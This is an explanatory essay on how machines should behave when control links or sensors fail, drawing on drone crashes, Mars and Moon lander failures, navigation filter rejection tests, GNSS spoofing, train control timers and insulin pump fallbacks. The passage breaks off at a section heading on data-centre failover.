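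When the signals stopped, the people on the ground also had to choose what to assume. The Army assumed the drone had crashed, whereas a probe's command-loss timer is designed on the assumption that the radio has broken. The drone was still crossing two states, and was flying at 12,000 feet or more by the time it reached the mountains. After a lost link, it is safer to assume that the drone is still flying and could be anywhere its fuel allows, until searchers find the wreck or the fuel must have run out, which takes about nine hours for a Shadow.

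### Who was flying the RQ-4B?

The RQ-4B Global Hawk is a large surveillance drone that flies far above airliners. One crashed near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota on August 6, 2021. The trouble began with its radio connection still up. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* and press accounts of the full investigation allow a fairly detailed reconstruction.

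At 6:16 a.m., the workstation of the pilot flying the mission locked up. The pilot had requested several detailed status reports within a minute. Investigators noted that the timing of the requests matched the lockup, but they did not establish its cause. The pilot could no longer control the aircraft, which turned for home on a stored route. Procedure called for the pilot to cut the ground station's connection promptly. If the pilot had done so, the aircraft would have landed by itself, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*.

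The pilot left the connection up, and the aircraft did not descend as planned. According to the FlightGlobal article *USAF pins RQ-4B loss on crew error, control logic ignorance*, an earlier command had overridden the aircraft's altitude, so it was at 54,000 feet, 19,000 feet higher than originally planned. Presumably the override stayed in force as long as the software registered a connected ground station, although the published accounts don't make this explicit. The aircraft was too high to land, so it began a missed approach, the stored route for making another landing attempt. The pilot did not cut the connection until the aircraft was passing the final approach fix, where the last descent to the runway starts.

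A second pilot and an instructor then connected from the station that handles take-offs and landings. They needed to send a new route, but the pilot sent another altitude override, which left the aircraft about 4,000 feet too high when it came round again. Neither of them noticed. The stored logic contained no second go-around, so the aircraft tried to land and overshot the base. It hit a field 6.8 miles north of the runway at 7:27, 71 minutes after the lockup, without hurting anyone.

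Twice, the crew's understanding of who was in control did not match how the aircraft's software was operating. After the lockup, the first pilot had no working controls, but the software still registered a connected ground station. After the second crew connected, they could change the aircraft's height, but it kept following a stored route whose rules they did not know. This partial control probably did more damage than a complete loss of contact would have done.

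The investigation board's president blamed the second pilot's choice of commands and the instructor's failure to correct it. CHIRP's *USAF RQ-4B Accident Report*, a commentary by a British aviation safety charity, places more emphasis on the crew's poor understanding of the control logic and calls for very thorough training of civilian operators. Training would help, but the design also relied heavily on one person. With the workstation frozen, a safe outcome required the pilot to deliberately give up the last connection to the aircraft, which is unnatural in an emergency.

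An ordinary heartbeat might not have caught the first mismatch, because it shows only that a connection exists. A radio or background program can keep sending heartbeats while the pilot's screen is frozen. A stricter check would have the software that accepts the pilot's commands send the heartbeat, so that the heartbeat stops if that software locks up. For the second mismatch, the aircraft could report its active route and overrides whenever a new crew connects, and the crew could confirm them before sending any commands. Both checks add parts that can fail, so they would cause some false alarms.

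### Rules for flying out of sight

US rules mostly avoid the problem by keeping drones where people can see them. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight. If the link fails while a drone is in sight, someone can at least watch where it goes and warn others.

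Part 108 would make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine. The FAA proposed the rule in August 2025 and sent a final version for White House review on July 10, 2026. The final version's contents were not yet public (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The FAA missed Congress's December 7 deadline, and the rule was still under review the next morning (Ryan 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the final text appears, the proposal is the best guide to what the FAA will require.

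According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposal would require operators to ensure reliable communications and have procedures for lost links. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet, within areas approved by the FAA, so a drone that climbs to regain its signal could exceed the altitude limit. Operators would also have to report any loss of control or unplanned landing, according to another law firm, Crowell & Moring. Such reports could be used to count how often lost-link procedures work, which the three military accidents cannot show.

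Pilots of small aircraft object to a different part of the proposal, which in some circumstances would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists exceptions around airports, in some controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The pilots' association AOPA wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether it broadcasts or not. A lost link strengthens AOPA's case, because nobody on the ground can then steer the drone away from an aircraft that its own equipment has missed.

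The proposal also requires "adequate communications coverage". Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticises it for not setting a threshold and suggests, as an example, a link that is available more than 99% of the time and delays signals by no more than 250 milliseconds. But an availability figure doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Over ten hours, 99% availability allows six minutes without a link. If those minutes were split into 360 one-second gaps, they would hardly affect a drone flying at 40 metres per second, but in a single six-minute gap the drone would fly more than 14 kilometres without a pilot.

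## Two lost landers and the question of when to trust a sensor

A drone that loses its control link can circle until its fuel runs low, but a descending lander can't wait. Hovering burns the fuel it needs for touchdown, and it can't hover at all under a parachute. If two instruments disagree, the onboard software has to resolve the conflict within seconds. Some steps are also irreversible, since a lander can't recover its parachute after dropping it.

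People on Earth can seldom help a lander during its descent. Even when Mars is at its closest, a signal takes about six minutes to get there and back. That is as long as the whole descent of Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016. A round trip to the Moon takes under three seconds, and the Japanese company ispace kept contact with its HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander until it crashed there in 2023, according to SpaceNews. But the company's account of the failure mentions no attempt to correct the lander from the ground.

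Both landers checked their data by comparing two sources. One was an inertial measurement unit, which senses rotation and acceleration. A computer can add up its readings to track the lander's speed, position and attitude (the direction it is pointing). The other was a radar or laser that measured the distance to the ground. In both crashes, the radar or laser was right and the computer's estimate was wrong.

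### Schiaparelli: "below ground" at 3.7 kilometres

*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), ESA's inquiry report, describes the descent almost second by second. Schiaparelli opened its parachute at about twice the speed of sound and began to swing beneath it, roughly two and a half times a second. For a moment it rotated faster than its gyroscopes could measure, and the inertial unit raised a saturation flag, which marks a reading as off the scale. While the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The real rotations largely cancelled out, but the assumed ones added up to an attitude error of about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was nearly upside down.

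The error depended on how long the flag stayed set. Engineers believed it lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it when the project accepted the unit. At an illustrative limit of 150 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds would add about 2 degrees of error, while 1.1 seconds would add 165 degrees. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

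The swinging soon died down, and Schiaparelli descended normally for almost a minute with the wrong attitude in its memory. Then the radar came on. It measured distance along its beam, and the software converted that distance into a height:

altitude = measured distance × cos(angle from the vertical).

The cosine of an angle above 90 degrees is negative, so at 165 degrees a measured distance of 4,000 metres becomes an altitude of about −3,860 metres.

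The software compared the radar with the inertial data, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. After a time limit, it used the radar readings anyway, because the lander could not land without them. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar error, so they included no check on the attitude estimate. The software calculated an altitude below zero, so it released the parachute and lit the thrusters. It was programmed to switch them off once the lander's combined potential and kinetic energy fell below a threshold, and the large negative altitude met that condition at once. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

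This was a missed fault. Accepting the radar's readings was correct, but combining them with an incorrect attitude estimate was a mistake. SOHO's controllers had also misjudged which of two disagreeing instruments was faulty, but they had hours to check.

The lander already had evidence that its attitude estimate was wrong, because a radar pointing at the sky would not have received echoes from the ground. Tolker-Nielsen recommends simple sanity checks that would reject a negative altitude or a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. Rejecting an impossible altitude still leaves the lander without a usable one, so the report also calls for backup landing modes. It suggests that the radar itself could have supplied enough information about the attitude for a soft landing.

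A spare inertial unit would probably have helped less. The project had dropped its redundant electronics because it was short of money, but a second identical unit would have swung under the same parachute and very likely saturated too, in a common-cause failure.

### HAKUTO-R: a correct reading thrown away

HAKUTO-R's descent went well at first, and the altitude computed from inertial data agreed with the laser's. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the laser's altitude reading jumped by the same amount. Inertial sensors register only the lander's own motion, so they couldn't detect the change in terrain.

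The software classed the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the laser. This false rejection came from a deliberate safeguard. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the rule was there "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". Jatan Mehta, a space writer, presumes that the software kept rejecting the laser's readings for the rest of the descent (*Moon Monday #129*).

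At the scheduled landing time the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second, as it should have been just above the surface, but it was about 5 kilometres up. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), it kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel. It then fell and hit the Moon at more than 100 metres per second. The crater rim accounts for only 3 of the 5 kilometres. The published accounts don't explain the rest, although an inertial estimate drifts when no measurement corrects it.

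The rejection rule had made more sense for the original landing site, a plain with few craters, where a sudden jump of 3 kilometres would almost certainly have meant a broken laser. ispace changed the site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, but it did not adapt the rule to the new terrain, which its simulations did not adequately cover.

Schiaparelli's five-second time limit would probably have saved HAKUTO-R by bringing a correct altitude back into the calculation. Because Schiaparelli could not land without its radar, HAKUTO-R's rule would not have saved it. Neither trusting nor ignoring the altimeter is therefore a safe default for every lander.

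### How one rejection leads to the next

Many navigation systems use a Kalman filter. This is a procedure that predicts the next reading, compares it with the real one, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. NASA's handbook on the subject, by Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, sets out the usual rejection test. For a single altitude reading, it comes down to rejecting the reading if

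(measured − predicted)² / (*P* + *R*) > *k*².

*P* is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction, and *R* is the variance of the sensor's noise. The square root of *P* + *R* is the typical difference between the prediction and the sensor reading, and the system tolerates differences of up to *k* times that size.

Suppose the expected error is 100 metres and the limit is 500 metres, so that *k* is 5. These numbers are invented, because ispace's account doesn't give the lander's settings. If errors follow a normal distribution, the test rejects a sound reading only about once in 1.7 million. Now suppose the lander crosses a crater rim when the software predicts an altitude of 6,000 metres, and the laser reads 9,000. The 3,000-metre difference is 30 times the expected error, so something is certainly wrong, but the test would give the same result whether the laser had failed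 or the ground had dropped.

The software rejects the reading and leaves its estimate unchanged. A second later the lander is 50 metres lower. The software predicts 5,950 metres, the laser reads 8,950, and the difference is still 3,000. The software rejects every later reading too, however accurate the laser is, because only an accepted reading could correct the prediction. After two minutes the predicted altitude reaches zero while the lander is still 3 kilometres up.

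A well-tuned filter can partly correct itself, since *P* should grow while no readings get through. But Carpenter and D'Souza warn that *P* can become too small, and the filter then starts rejecting good data. Tuning can cause this. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) proves that accepted readings always make a filter look more accurate than it is, because the test has already removed the largest differences. With a limit of twice the expected error, the accepted readings suggest an error of 88 metres when the true figure is 100. If engineers then tighten the limit to match, the filter rejects almost 8% of sound readings instead of under 5%.

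### Letting the sensor back in

The simplest change is to widen the limit. At 3,500 metres, the example filter would accept the jump at the crater rim, but it would also accept any fault up to that size, which is far too much near the ground. Adding a terrain map to the prediction would avoid this problem, because the prediction would then include the jump. This would require an accurate map and a good enough estimate of the lander's horizontal position to determine when it was over the rim.

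A limit can also widen with time. Suppose the expected error grows by 5 metres for every second without an accepted reading. After 100 seconds it reaches 600 metres, and a limit of five times the expected error is 3,000 metres, just wide enough for the lander to accept the laser's readings again. By then the lander has descended 5 kilometres. Faster growth would shorten the wait, but for a broken laser as well as a working one.

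Another approach is to count rejected readings that agree with one another. *Reflection-Robust Stereo Visual-Inertial Odometry via Kalman-Filtered Ground-Height Estimation* (Hwang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter for indoor robots, whose cameras can mistake reflections in a shiny floor for objects below it. The filter rejects a floor height that differs too much from its estimate. But if the most recent heights were all rejected and agree within a fixed band, it resets its estimate to their average. In a building where the floor dropped at a stairway, the filter first rejected the lower floor, then switched to it. The sensors were handheld or on a cart, so a wrong reset would have done little harm.

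A lander that waits for more readings to agree is less likely to accept bad ones, but it loses height while it waits. Suppose a broken laser gives readings scattered at random over a range of 10 kilometres, and the lander counts readings as agreeing if they lie within 200 metres of the first, after allowing for the descent. Three bad readings in a row would agree about once in 625 tries, and five about once in 390,000. At one reading per second and a descent speed of 50 metres per second, waiting for five readings uses 250 metres of height. The lander can spare that at 9 kilometres, but at 200 metres it would hit the ground first. No number of readings protects against a laser that adds 3 kilometres to every reading, because those readings still agree with one another.

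Software can also give a suspicious reading less influence instead of discarding it. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) does this for some of its camera-based measurements by treating a reading as noisier the further it lies beyond the limit. If the prediction and the laser contributed equally to the expected error in the crater example, an ordinary filter without a rejection test would move its estimate by 1,500 metres at the first reading after the rim, while this rule would move it by 81 metres. If *P* stayed constant, it would take 20 readings to bring the difference below 500 metres. However, a faulty laser would move the estimate just as far in the wrong direction.

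Removing the test isn't a good option either. Most navigation filters treat curved relationships as straight lines, an approximation that holds only for small corrections, so a single wildly wrong reading can do lasting damage to the estimate. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend letting operators set each type of measurement to "accept", which applies the test, "inhibit", which rejects every reading, or "force", which uses every reading whatever the test result. They also recommend letting operators reset *P* without changing the estimate, and having the system keep a backup estimate. Operators can use these controls only if they have time to understand the problem, so during a landing the software would have to make most of these choices itself.

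### How aviation puts numbers on trust

Civil aviation requires satellite navigation to come with a stated bound on its error. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the standards, specifies how large an error is acceptable in each phase of flight and how often the error may exceed the bound without a warning.

The table shows values for a Category I precision approach, which guides an aircraft down towards the runway until the pilot can see it. The values come from the European GNSS Service Centre, which publishes the service definition for EGNOS, a European system that broadcasts corrections and warnings for GPS.

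| Measure | Meaning | Category I approach |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | The largest position error the operation can tolerate | 40 m horizontally; 35 to 10 m vertically |
| Protection level | A bound on the present error, which the receiver keeps recalculating | Must stay below the alert limit |
| Time to alert | The longest delay allowed before a warning reaches the user | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | The chance of an excessive error without a timely warning | 2 in 10 million per approach |

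Suppose the vertical alert limit is 35 metres. The pilot may continue if the receiver calculates a protection level of 22 metres, but must stop relying on the system if satellites drop out of view and the level rises to 38, even if the true error is only 2 metres. It is more dangerous if the protection level is 22 metres but the true error is 30. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* defines this as an out-of-tolerance condition, and the warning must arrive within six seconds even though the error is still inside the alert limit.

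The alert limit depends on what the aircraft is doing. CAAP's *Amendment to CAR ANS Part 6* (2023), the Philippine aviation authority's version of the ICAO standard, sets it at 7.4 kilometres over an ocean. An error of 3 kilometres would be tolerable there but 75 times the limit on a precision approach. The crater example was much cruder because it used the same 500-metre limit at every height.

For Category I approaches, ICAO also limits the chance of the service failing unexpectedly to 8 in a million per 15 seconds, which restricts false rejections. Over a 150-second approach that comes to about 8 in 100,000, or 400 times the integrity risk. Aviation can favour false rejections this heavily because a pilot who loses guidance can climb away and try again. In practice it tolerates even more interruptions. In issue 3.5 of its service definition, EGNOS met the integrity requirement, but its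 promised limit on interruptions was over 12 times looser than ICAO's, even in its core area. ICAO guidance allows authorities to publish such approaches anyway, with extra precautions if needed. A lander can't use the same ratio, because rejecting a good altimeter may be as fatal as trusting a bad one.

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) lets a receiver check satellites against one another without help from the ground. A receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and correct its clock. With a fifth, it can detect that one signal doesn't fit, but it can't tell which, because any four of the five give a consistent answer. With a sixth, it can leave out each satellite in turn and look for the one whose removal makes the other five agree. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) describes this search as one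 of two main forms of RAIM. The other fits a position to all the signals and tests the residuals, which are the differences between the measured distances and those the fitted position implies.

### False signals that agree with one another

RAIM works well when one satellite's clock fails, because the other satellites have no reason to show the same error. Spoofing, the broadcast of false navigation signals, is different. The measured distance to satellite *i* is

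*ρᵢ* = (distance from the receiver to satellite *i*) + (clock error).

An attacker can choose a false location, calculate what *ρᵢ* would be there for every satellite, and transmit a matching set of signals. The receiver then calculates that false position with residuals close to zero, and leaving out any satellite gives the same wrong answer. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes another attack, meaconing, in which someone rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay and the receiver calculates a wrong position without detecting anything unusual.

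Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise. It is generally easier to recognise than spoofing, because the receiver loses its position instead of reporting a wrong one. Both have become common. The airline association IATA counted 67% more jamming reports and 193% more spoofing reports in 2025 than in 2023, according to Aviacionaldia's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported that nearly 123,000 flights over Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Sweden experienced interference between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). They traced the interference to Russian territory.

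Counts that rely on pilots' reports are probably far too low. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites an *Aviation Week* article in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reports about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The article also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. Slides from a September workshop by ICAO (2026) compare pilots' reports with interference that equipment detected between December 2025 and May 2026. Each month, pilots reported only 2.6% to 8.1% of it, which implies that the real total was 12 to 38 times the reported one. That comparison combines jamming and spoofing, so it doesn't test the figure of 50 directly, but it also suggests heavy underreporting.

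Aviation authorities' response to interference is still incomplete. EASA revised its safety bulletin on the subject in July 2026, and the additions include standard phrases for pilots and air traffic controllers (EASA, 2026). In the United States, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration had not completed its risk assessments for spoofing and jamming and lacked a defined way to detect all such threats in real time.

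A stronger check compares satellite positions with something the attacker doesn't control. An aircraft's inertial system is one option, since no radio signal can reach its gyroscopes. But many aircraft use satellite positions to correct the drift in their inertial estimates, so a false position can make the inertial estimate wrong too. ICAO's slides report a persistent effect on navigation in an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that spoofers had first affected over the Black Sea.

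More sources of position data help only if an attacker can't falsify them together. Smartphones also locate themselves by Wi-Fi and mobile networks, and *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) found in tests that coordinated attacks on several sources were highly effective. Defences designed only for attacks on satellite signals could not stop them. The paper extends RAIM to all the phone's sources, including its motion sensors. This method detected attacks within five seconds, with few false alarms. Signal strength can also help reveal false signals, because those from a single transmitter can lack the variation in strength of signals from satellites spread across the sky.

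A patient attacker can also get past a rejection test. If the filter with the 500-metre limit moves its estimate halfway to each reading it accepts, an attacker can shift the false position by 50 metres per reading without the difference between prediction and measurement ever exceeding 100 metres. After 60 readings the false position is 3 kilometres from the true one, and the filter has accepted every reading. A backup estimate that takes no satellite corrections would reveal the growing gap, but it also drifts. If it may be wrong by 1 kilometre after an hour, an attacker who moves the position by less than that in an hour can stay hidden.

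## Expiring permission in train control and insulin pumps

A drone's timeout starts a procedure after the link fails. Designers can also limit what a machine may do after the link fails by giving it an expiring permission while the link still works. This is authority to act that lapses at a set time or place unless someone renews it. The permission ends whether the radio has broken or the sender has crashed, so the machine doesn't have to work out why contact was lost. Computers in data centres use a similar arrangement, called a lease. For trains and insulin pumps, simple arithmetic gives the most harm that losing the link can add.

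### Permission to run to a point

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a signalling standard in which a computer on the train supervises its speed. On ETCS Level 2 lines, a trackside computer called the radio block centre sends each train a movement authority by radio. This is permission to run as far as a stated point, called the end of authority. As the line ahead clears, the centre sends new authorities that reach further.

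A train that loses radio contact still stops before the end of its authority. In full supervision mode, it already has all the train and track data it needs on board, according to a glossary from the transport workers' federation ETF (2019). Its computer brakes if the driver is going too fast to stop in time.

But a limit on place alone doesn't protect a train if the track ahead becomes blocked. If a tree falls across the line after the centre has issued an authority, a signaller can order an emergency stop, but a train without a working radio won't receive the order. ETCS also has a radio contact timer, which DB Netz (2022), which ran most of Germany's rail network, set to 40 seconds. The timer counts from when the centre created the last message received, so slow delivery can't extend the permission. If a message takes 15 seconds to arrive, only 25 seconds remain.

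A train at 160 km/h travels about 1.8 kilometres in 40 seconds. Suppose its last authority reached 10 kilometres ahead and its brakes slow it by 0.7 metres per second every second (both figures are invented). Braking then takes another 1.4 kilometres, so the train stops after 3.2 kilometres, well inside its authority. Without the timer, it would have run at full speed for 8.6 kilometres, or more than three minutes, before braking for the end of authority. If the authority had reached only 2 kilometres, the train would have had to brake after about 600 metres, long before the timer ran out.

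### What stopping a train costs

Each national railway chooses what happens when the timer runs out. The European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for drivers, lists three options: a train trip, which applies the emergency brakes; the ordinary service brakes; or no reaction, in which case the train may continue only to the end of its authority.

DB Netz chose the service brakes. A short radio gap then takes little speed off the train, because the computer releases the brakes as soon as a new, consistent message arrives. If contact returned after 45 seconds, the train in the example would have lost about 13 km/h. If the train stops without receiving a new authority, the computer shortens the old one to the train's current position. The driver then needs the signaller's permission to continue, so the train can't set off again on outdated information.

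Standing still is a good safe state for most trains, but it causes delay. On German Level 2 lines, trains moving on the staff's own responsibility are limited to 40 km/h. At that speed, 5 kilometres take seven and a half minutes instead of just under two. The loss of a radio block centre would also be a common-cause failure, and the trains that depend on it would have to queue for the signaller's permission, much like robotaxis that all get stuck at once.

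Stopping in a tunnel can be dangerous as well as cause delay, because passengers may be far from an exit. A train with a fire on board should usually leave the tunnel before it stops, but the timer measures only how long the radio has been silent, so it could stop the train inside. The handbook exempts areas that the railway has identified in advance as radio holes. A railway could use this exemption to keep trains running through a tunnel without coverage, but they would miss any emergency stop sent while they were inside.

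ETCS also checks the information that trains read from balises, which are transponders between the rails. A missed balise, a garbled message or a mismatch in the message counters can trigger the brakes. This favours false rejections, which is reasonable where stopping is usually safe. Engineers can reduce false rejections by duplicating a balise, because the train generally ignores an error in one if it has read the other correctly.

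### Insulin while the user sleeps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. An insulin pump delivers a steady background supply, called the basal rate, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals and corrections. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and an algorithm uses the readings to adjust the pump. While the user sleeps, often nobody is supervising the system, although an alarm may wake someone.

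An insulin pump has no safe state equivalent to a stationary train. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. Stopping insulin is harmless for a short time, but over several hours glucose can rise enough to put the user in hospital. Nobody can remove insulin from the body once the pump has delivered it. Even fast-acting insulin takes more than an hour to reach its peak effect, so an overdose shows up late. The usual remedy is to eat something sugary, which requires the user to be awake.

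When readings stop, most systems therefore take a middle course by default and return to a basal rate that the user and their doctors set beforehand. In the approved Control-IQ system, automatic adjustment continues for up to 20 minutes without the sensor, and the pump then delivers the programmed rate, up to 3 units an hour, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology*. A comparison by the diabetes educators' association ADCES (2026) describes what other systems on the US market do in this case.

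| System | What happens when sensor readings stop |
|---|---|
| Control-IQ (Tandem pumps) | Returns to the programmed rate after 20 minutes |
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, uses a basal rate set by its algorithm but no longer adjusts it for glucose |
| twiist | After a gap of more than 15 minutes, returns to the programmed rate within 30 minutes |
| iLet | Prompts the user to enter readings |

The iLet's prompt works at night only if it wakes someone. The other three need no answer, and resume normal adjustment when readings return.

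### The most that a lost link can add

OpenAPS, an open-source design for people who build their own automated system, shows in detail how a dose can expire. It runs on a small computer outside the pump, so either the link to the sensor or the link to the pump can fail. Every five minutes or so, the software reads the sensor, asks the pump how much insulin it has recently delivered, and predicts where glucose will end up:

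eventual glucose = current glucose − (sensitivity × insulin still active).

Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers the user's glucose. Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dL, one unit is still active, and each unit lowers glucose by 50. The predicted glucose is 150, so if the target is 100, the user needs one more unit. The basic version of the software, oref0, can't order a bolus, so it sets a temporary basal rate for 30 minutes. If the scheduled rate is 1 unit an hour, a temporary rate of 3 delivers the extra unit in that time.

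Now suppose the link fails just after the pump accepts the command. The pump itself ends the temporary rate after 30 minutes and returns to the schedule. The excess is at most (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1 unit, which lowers glucose by at most 50 mg/dL. More generally,

largest extra fall = sensitivity × (temporary rate − scheduled rate) × duration.

The duration of a command matters a lot. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a pump that accepts temporary rates lasting 30 minutes to 12 hours and keeps following its stored instructions when the controller is out of range. At the same rates, a 12-hour command could add 24 units of insulin, an overdose that could easily be fatal.

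OpenAPS also caps the rate at the pump's own maximum, three times the day's highest scheduled rate, or four times the current scheduled rate, whichever is lowest. Repeating a temporary rate only makes it last longer, whereas repeated boluses add up. If a bug sent the same command every five minutes for an hour, one-unit boluses would deliver 12 units in that hour, while the temporary rate in the example would add 2.

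These figures limit what the last command can add, but they don't guarantee a safe result. If the true glucose in the example was 150 instead of 200, the unit already active would have brought it down to the target of 100. The extra unit would take it to 50, which is dangerously low. OpenAPS therefore tries to choose each command so that running it to the end and then returning to the schedule would be the safest course even if nobody intervened.

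### False readings that arrive on time

An expiry time doesn't protect against a sensor that keeps reporting a wrong value, because every new reading can renew the permission. Three hours of falsely high readings could add 6 units at the rates above, enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL. To guard against this, OpenAPS also limits how much active insulin its automatic dosing can add. The default limit is zero, so the software can make up for insulin it withheld earlier but can't add more just because glucose is high. The user in the worked example must have raised this limit to at least one unit. A raised limit doesn't cap the whole night's dose, because the software can add more as the body uses up the earlier insulin.

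Such sensor errors do happen. In September 2024, Abbott recalled some FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that could read too high. epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) listed two reported injuries and no deaths at that point. A later recall, for readings that were too low, affected about 3 million sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's notice, *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The notice describes people who might eat too much or skip insulin because of a false reading, but doesn't give the number who used automated pumps. The figures therefore show that a plausible wrong reading can be dangerous, but not how often automated dosing increases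 the danger.

In an automated system, a falsely low reading can keep insulin switched off. OpenAPS sets the rate to zero for 30 minutes at a time and renews this while glucose appears low and isn't rising. Over eight hours, this would withhold 8 units from the user in the example. Omnipod 5 puts a time limit on stopping insulin as well as on delivering it. After a prolonged suspension, it raises an alarm and delivers its fallback rate until the user responds.

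A finger-prick test can catch a false sensor reading because it doesn't depend on the sensor. In a trial protocol, *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, participants test before breakfast and before the evening meal. They recalibrate the sensor if it reads more than 3 mmol/L (54 mg/dL) too high, an error that leads to too much insulin. But a fault that starts after the evening test can go unnoticed until morning.

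### When expiry limits the harm

Expiry works best when a machine can act in small steps. A railway can authorise a train's journey a few kilometres at a time, and a pump can deliver a temporary rate in small amounts, but expiry cannot stop a bolus that is already in the body. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026* (2025) reports that Tandem began a recall of 122,958 pumps in August 2025 because a software defect could trigger unexpected automatic boluses when users paired them with a particular sensor. Control-IQ's sleep setting switches off automatic correction boluses, according to patient information from the London hospital group UCLH. It still adjusts the basal rate and aims for a narrower glucose range.

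Before giving a small bolus, a newer version of OpenAPS called oref1 sets a zero basal rate as a fallback. The zero rate lasts long enough to bring glucose back to a safe range even if the user absorbs no more food. The bolus is also limited to a third of the insulin that oref1 calculates the user needs. If that need is 1.5 units and the scheduled rate is 1 unit an hour, the software can give 0.5 units at once, and 30 minutes at zero withholds the same amount. If the link fails just after the bolus, the pump has delivered some insulin early but none in excess. The one-third limit also helps if two controllers act at almost the same moment, since together they would give at most two thirds of the calculated dose.

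The fallback must also be tolerable for as long as the signal is lost. Expiry limits the harm from the last command, but the effect of an error in the fallback accumulates until the signal returns. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* warns that a badly set basal rate can leave users with persistently high or low glucose when automation stops. If the rate is 0.3 units an hour too high and the sensor sends no readings for seven hours, the pump delivers 2.1 units too many. At the same sensitivity as before, that lowers glucose by 105 mg/dL, twice as much as the expired command could.

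The hardware must keep working too. In a 2024 recall notice, the FDA describes a Tandem phone app that could crash and restart repeatedly. The resulting Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin.

Some alarms replace the tolerable fallback with a worse one. In November 2026, the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that could detect a blockage where there was none, a false rejection. The pump then stops delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts it. If the scheduled rate is 1 unit an hour, a user who sleeps through the alarm for six hours misses 6 units. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). Restarting automatically would be better after a false alarm, but it wouldn't help if the tube really was blocked, so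 the pump still has to wake someone.

Finally, the clock must run on the train or in the pump, because a command to stop can't get through a broken link. It must also count from the right moment, as the German timer does by starting when the centre creates a message. A pump's software must also handle time correctly when sensor readings resume after a gap. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a software version that could miscalculate the glucose trend across such a gap if the reading at either end was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The record covers only 85 Mobi pumps, although the same defect affected another Tandem model. Tandem told users to turn off automatic adjustment and let the pump follow its programmed rates.

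## Data centres that repair themselves while cut off from one another

A train or an insulin pump that loses contact does less than usual until contact returns, but a large website can often keep working normally because it has spare machines. Each of its databases typically has a primary, which accepts all changes ("writes"), and several replicas, which copy them. If the primary stops responding, software promotes a replica to take its place. This automatic failover can finish before anyone has read the first alarm.

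Failover software usually detects a silent primary by counting missed heartbeats, as a drone does with its link. A drone's response depends mainly on whether the link is down, but the right failover response also depends on why the primary is silent. If the primary has crashed, promoting a replica restores the service. If only the connection has failed, the primary may still be accepting writes from customers who can reach it, and the promotion creates a second primary. Both could then sell the last seat on the same flight. No reply arrives in either case, and a longer silence makes a crash the more likely explanation but never a certain one.

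### GitHub: a 43-second break and a day of repairs

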